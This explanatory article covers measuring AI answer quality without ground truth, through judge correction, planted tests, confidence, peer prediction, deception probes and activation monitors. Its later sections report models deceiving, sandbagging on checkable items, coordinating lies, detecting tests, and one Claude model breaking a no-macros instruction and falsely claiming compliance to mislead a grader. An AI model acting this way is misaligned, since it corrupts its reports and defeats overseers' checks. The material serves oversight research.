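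Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the judge adds. With n labels among N judged answers, the sample is worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. If ρ² is 0.4, then 100 labels among 1,000 answers are worth about 156. Arawjo advises against using a judge with ρ² below 0.2 and recommends at least 30 labels for each condition compared.

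For the judge in the earlier example, ρ² is 0.375. The three methods then compare as follows, with 200 labels, unlimited verdicts and a true accuracy of 50%:

| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Correction from TPR and FPR | 8.9 |
| Labels alone | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.5 |

Prediction-powered inference is more precise here, but the labelled answers must be a random sample of those being judged. The TPR and FPR correction works even if the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

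That condition can fail when a developer compares two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

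A judge's scores still need correcting even when they agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, probably because a consistent judge makes even a small bias look like a real difference. In one simulated example, a judge that favoured long answers agreed well with a person (0.83), but its scores showed no benefit from instructions to write plainly. Labelling 15 items in each condition revealed an improvement of 1.4 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true 1.5.

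Developers can also send the harder items to the more reliable rater. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), whether this helps depends partly on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. If errors are equally likely on every item, choosing which items to send makes little difference. Developers must also give less weight in the average to items that were more likely to be selected, or the estimate will overrepresent the hard items.

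### Planted tests

A developer running an audit has to wait for errors to turn up, but in a planted test the developer creates the errors and so knows the right verdict in advance.

Researchers can test the judge on **known errors** by putting one mistake into each of half the verified solutions and mixing these with the rest. The judge's pass rate on the unaltered solutions estimates its TPR, and its pass rate on the altered ones estimates its FPR. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors of this kind.

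Errors planted in correct solutions may be easier for a judge to spot than a model's own mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 95% of intact solutions and 20% of damaged ones, but would pass 40% of a student's real mistakes. If it passes 65% of the student's answers, correcting for the judge's errors with the rates from the planted test would put the student's accuracy at 60%, when it is actually about 45%. During training, the developer should also add verified mistakes from the latest version of the student to the test set, because reinforcement learning favours whichever mistakes the judge misses. On a test set fixed before training, the judge's pass rate could stay steady while it accepts a growing share of the student's new errors.

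A **reversed answer** is a verified answer changed to its opposite, for example from "increases" to "decreases", with the same style and length. A judge that passes both versions is probably responding to the presentation. If the judge compares two answers, swapping their order shows whether it chooses whichever comes first. If it chooses the same wrong answer in both orders, it has a different fault, which only the known answer reveals.

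**User opinions.** A test for sycophancy can ask each question without an opinion, with the user suggesting the right answer, and with the user suggesting a particular wrong one. Sycophancy should raise accuracy when the user suggests the right answer and lower it when the user suggests the wrong one. Repeating the neutral version shows how often answers change by chance. For example, a model might first answer 200 questions correctly, then switch to the suggested wrong answer on 30 of them, a rate of 15%. If it gives that answer on only 4 of the 200 when asked again neutrally, or 2%, the user's opinion accounts for about 13 percentage points of the switching.

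### Items that nobody can check

All these estimates cover only the items the developer could verify, which are often the easy ones. Suppose a developer samples 400 answers, verifies 300 without finding an error, and drops the other 100 as too difficult. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate for checkable items at 1%. But if a quarter of all items are uncheckable, and all of those answers are wrong, the overall error rate could be as high as about 26%, and verifying more easy items would barely lower that limit.

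Easy items in the labelled set can also make a judge look too reliable, since most judges in Krumdick and colleagues' tests graded worse on questions they couldn't answer. If the labelled set leaves such questions out, the measured error rates will be too low for the unlabelled items, and neither correction method can detect this from the labelled items alone.

It makes sense to draw the sample before looking at how hard each item is to verify, and to report any items that remain unsettled as unknown. Spending several days on each of 60 hard items may be more useful than checking 600 easy ones. Planted tests can cover some of the gap, but only for kinds of error the developer has thought of.

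Deception is harder to handle, because the model may behave differently on items that look checkable. If the developer chooses which items to verify after the model has answered, the model can't tell in advance exactly which ones will be checked. But it may still detect which types are easy to check, such as maths problems with short numerical answers, and answer all of those accurately. Planted tests have the same weakness if the model can distinguish them from ordinary items. A clean result is then evidence only of how the model behaves when it detects a likely check, and more labels of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves otherwise.

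## Finding errors when no trusted answers exist

When nobody can verify a stronger model's answers, a developer has only indirect evidence: how confident the model is, whether other models agree with it, whether its answers are consistent with each other, and what its activations contain. Some of this evidence can prove an answer wrong, but none of it can confirm that an answer is right.

### Confidence

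A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the other 10%. To help, its confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

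*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) measured both qualities on open research problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimated a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

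The estimates were so far off that guessing 50% for every problem would have been more accurate. But they still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70.

These forecasts were made before the work began, so they don't measure confidence in a finished answer. Keeping only problems rated above 50% also tends to select those whose chances the model overestimated. Nine successes are too few to measure a ranking precisely.

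Stronger models are often better calibrated, but not reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models weren't always better calibrated, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A developer who measured overconfidence on easy, checkable questions would therefore underestimate it on hard ones.

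Ranking answers by confidence can also fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task, judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers, so sending the low-confidence answers to a person to check would not have singled out the errors. A model's account of its own mistakes did not help either, because one model that explained its error in detail was also the least accurate and most confident when tested blind.

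Part of the problem is how models report confidence. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can state near-maximum confidence even when its activations contain a signal that it is probably wrong. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence followed this signal reduced the calibration error in every model tested.

Training can also lower false confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut the share of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence from 92.2% to 4.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. This doesn't show that the model learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. It was right only 36% of the time, so reporting 36% confidence in every answer would have cut the share to 0%.

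A model's confidence can reveal mistakes it has some doubt about, but not answers that are confidently wrong. A sycophantic model may become more confident once the user has agreed with it, and a deceptive one can report any confidence level.

### Agreement among judges

Agreement between two models is only as informative as their errors are independent. Take two judges who each give the right verdict on 80% of yes/no items:

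| | Independent errors | Second judge repeats 90% of the first judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| **How often they agree** | 68% | 96% |
| **How often they are right when they agree** | 94% | 81% |

The judges in the second column agree far more often, but when they agree, they are barely more accurate than one judge alone, which is right 80% of the time. A developer without ground truth sees only the first row, and so may find the higher agreement reassuring.

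Different kinds of judge might make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 items from seven benchmarks with human judgments. One decision model was Jev, and the ordinary judges were cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

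On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the ordinary judges' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The three companies' more expensive models also made these errors.

Some of these apparent errors may be differences in convention, because most of the judges gave lower marks than people did on nearly every set of items with a graded scale. Human raters also disagreed a good deal with one another. Either way, developers face the problem that judges can agree with one another more than they agree with people. On ratings of AI assistants' replies, Jev and the ordinary judges agreed with one another at an average of 0.66, where 1 is perfect, but with the human labels at only 0.31.

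Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an ordinary judge saved money but added little accuracy. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human labels to choose the best cut-off for "uncertain", the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

A second judge can still expose a confident mistake that only one model makes. It is less likely to expose sycophancy if both judges read the user's opinion, or deception if the stronger model can mislead both.

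### Verdicts that cannot all be right

Disagreement between judges allows firmer conclusions than agreement. If two judges give opposite verdicts on whether an answer is correct, one of them must be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this fact to build an alarm. The developer sets a minimum accuracy for the judges, then checks whether any possible answer key would let all of them meet it. If none would, at least one judge is below the minimum.

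Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect, and the developer requires both to be at least 90% accurate. They disagree on 30 answers. Each disagreement is a mistake by one of them, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. Two judges who were each at least 90% accurate would have made at most 20, so they can't both meet the requirement. At least one judge has made 15 or more mistakes and is at most 85% accurate.

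The developer may not need the individual verdicts. If one judge passes 80 answers and the other passes 45, they must disagree on at least 35.

The alarm never goes off by mistake, provided that the questions have right answers. But it doesn't show which judge is at fault, and the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the judges are accurate. If the two judges had disagreed on only 10 of the 100 answers, they could both have met the 90% standard, or both have been wrong on the other 90.

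The alarm can be hard to trigger. Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates it with 25 comparisons between two chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by a group of researchers, who chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The two graders disagreed on 9 comparisons. If the first answer was really better in 6 comparisons, the second in 16, and the other 3 were ties, both graders would be more than 60% accurate on each of these three kinds of item. The paper's conclusion that they can't both be more than 50% accurate on all three is therefore wrong.

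### Consistency checks on one model

The same reasoning applies to a single model's answers to related questions. A few rules hold whatever the truth turns out to be:

- The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 1.
- Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.
- An event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035.
- The answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on who is asking.

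When a model's answers violate a consistency rule, at least one of them is wrong, and the violation can show the minimum size of the error. If a model gives a 70% chance that a drug works and a 50% chance that it doesn't, the two probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%. At least one of them must be off by 10 points or more, whatever the correct probability is.

A model's answers, like a set of labels, can be consistent and still wrong, so passing a consistency check doesn't prove them correct. For example, a model that gives a drug a 99% chance of working and a 1% chance of failing passes because the probabilities add up to 100%, even if the drug is useless. A confidently wrong answer passes whenever the model's related answers follow from the same mistake.

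The last rule is the most useful one against sycophancy. A developer can ask the same yes/no question in two separate conversations, once as a user who believes "yes" and once as a user who believes "no". If the model's answer changes on 30 of 200 questions, exactly 30 of the 60 answers to those questions are wrong. The developer can count these errors without knowing the correct answers. The total may be higher, because the model may also be wrong on questions where its answer stayed the same.

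Deception is harder to catch because a false story can be coherent. Asking the model about different parts of the story in separate conversations may help, since it has to keep its answers consistent without seeing the earlier ones. Training a model to pass these checks would make them less informative, because it could learn to be consistently wrong.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to make honesty the best policy even when nobody can check the answers. Economists developed it for surveys and online crowd work, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. It scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other models' answers:

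1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. One participant is the source, whose answer gets the score. Another is the target.
3. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer.
4. The source's score is log P(target | source) − log P(target).
5. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's scores as a source are averaged.

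If reading the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the score is −0.92. If it leaves the probability unchanged, the score is zero.

Honest answers should score well because they all depend on the same facts. By a classical theorem, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for agents with different priors, as long as there are many agents from the same population.

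The theorem doesn't rule out equilibria besides honesty. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert learned to expect it, their answers would predict one another as well as honest answers do.

#### Results with weak experts

Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then tested whether the scores separated the two. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. This may be because a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what the source tells it, and honest and misleading sources therefore affect its predictions more.

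Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it with DPO on 120,000 pairs ranked by peer prediction then recovered most of the loss, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on pairs ranked by an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

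Telling honest models from deceptive ones isn't the same as telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how closely each method's scores tracked whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
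| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because correlations tend to be low when one of the two variables has only two values, here right and wrong. The change of sign matters more, because it means that with the 7B expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers above right ones. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy by topic, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

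#### Shared mistakes and coordination

Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so it does little to correct false beliefs. If most participants share a misconception, one participant's wrong answer can raise the probability of another's from 0.5 to 0.8 and score 0.47, the same as a correct answer would. A lone participant with the right answer might lower that probability to 0.3 and score −0.51. In theory, a better-informed answer can help the expert predict other models' mistakes, but a weak expert may not be able to use it that way.

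Coordination is a problem too, because the theorem covers only one participant who lies while the others stay honest. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The deceptive models were each told to deceive, but they weren't told to coordinate their lies. A group that did coordinate could be harder to catch.

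However, the method does more than follow the majority. The same pattern appeared with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Copies of one model are still a poor choice of participants for finding errors, because they make many of the same errors.

### Probes for deception

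Deception is a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its output, so examining its activations is a more direct test. Researchers train deception probes to distinguish activations associated with deceptive text from those associated with honest text.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work. The probe for falsification, in which an agent makes something up, had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers set it to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the records with falsification, and when they set it to flag 1%, it caught 18.9%.

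Deception may be rare, in which case even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a detector catches 57% of deceptive answers and flags 2% of honest ones, and 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive. It flags 57 deceptive answers and about 2,000 honest ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged answers are deceptive. The flags can still help in choosing which answers to investigate, but a flag alone isn't enough to conclude that an answer is deceptive.

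The agents in this test were Gemini models, and the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. The probes could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but not a lie that only Gemini's own activations would reveal.

Probes trained to detect one kind of lie also tend to work poorly on other kinds. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reviews earlier work in which detectors often failed on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie. Simple probes can mistake negation for lying. A probe trained on statements such as "the sky is green" may react to the word "not" in another sentence, regardless of whether that sentence is true.

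### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that needs no question in advance. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives the activations at one token and writes a short description of them.
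2. The second copy reads only that description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, while the second copy learns to reconstruct them better.

Both copies first practise on summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions readable. The reconstructions eventually capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often include false claims about the text the model has just read. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, and when they recur at several tokens.

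The tool has nevertheless revealed what looks like deception. During one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing of the kind.

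The tool can also help show whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They found such signs in 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing.

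Nobody knows what the model represented in these cases, so the true error rate can't be calculated. The researchers instead checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. When they made test prompts more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. It also missed obvious cases. In one evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected that suspicion, partly because the 50 tokens covered little of a long answer.

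A tool may find no problem because of which layer it reads. In another experiment, the researchers used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models and to hide this. An automated investigator found the underlying cause more often with the tool, even without access to the model's training data. The successful version of the tool read activations from just before the middle of the network. A version that read a later layer picked up some of the model's odd habits, but its output never mentioned reward models.

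### Monitors in use

As written reasoning becomes less revealing, developers need more evidence from models' internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

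Internal evidence is best suited to detecting deception, and sycophancy when the model represents the right answer but gives the one the user wants. It does little to reveal confidently wrong answers, because the model represents the false answer as true. It could also lose its value if developers used it as a reward. Penalising a model whenever a monitor flagged it might make the model more honest, or might only change its activations so that the monitor no longer flagged them. Without ground truth, anyone relying on that monitor could not tell which had happened.
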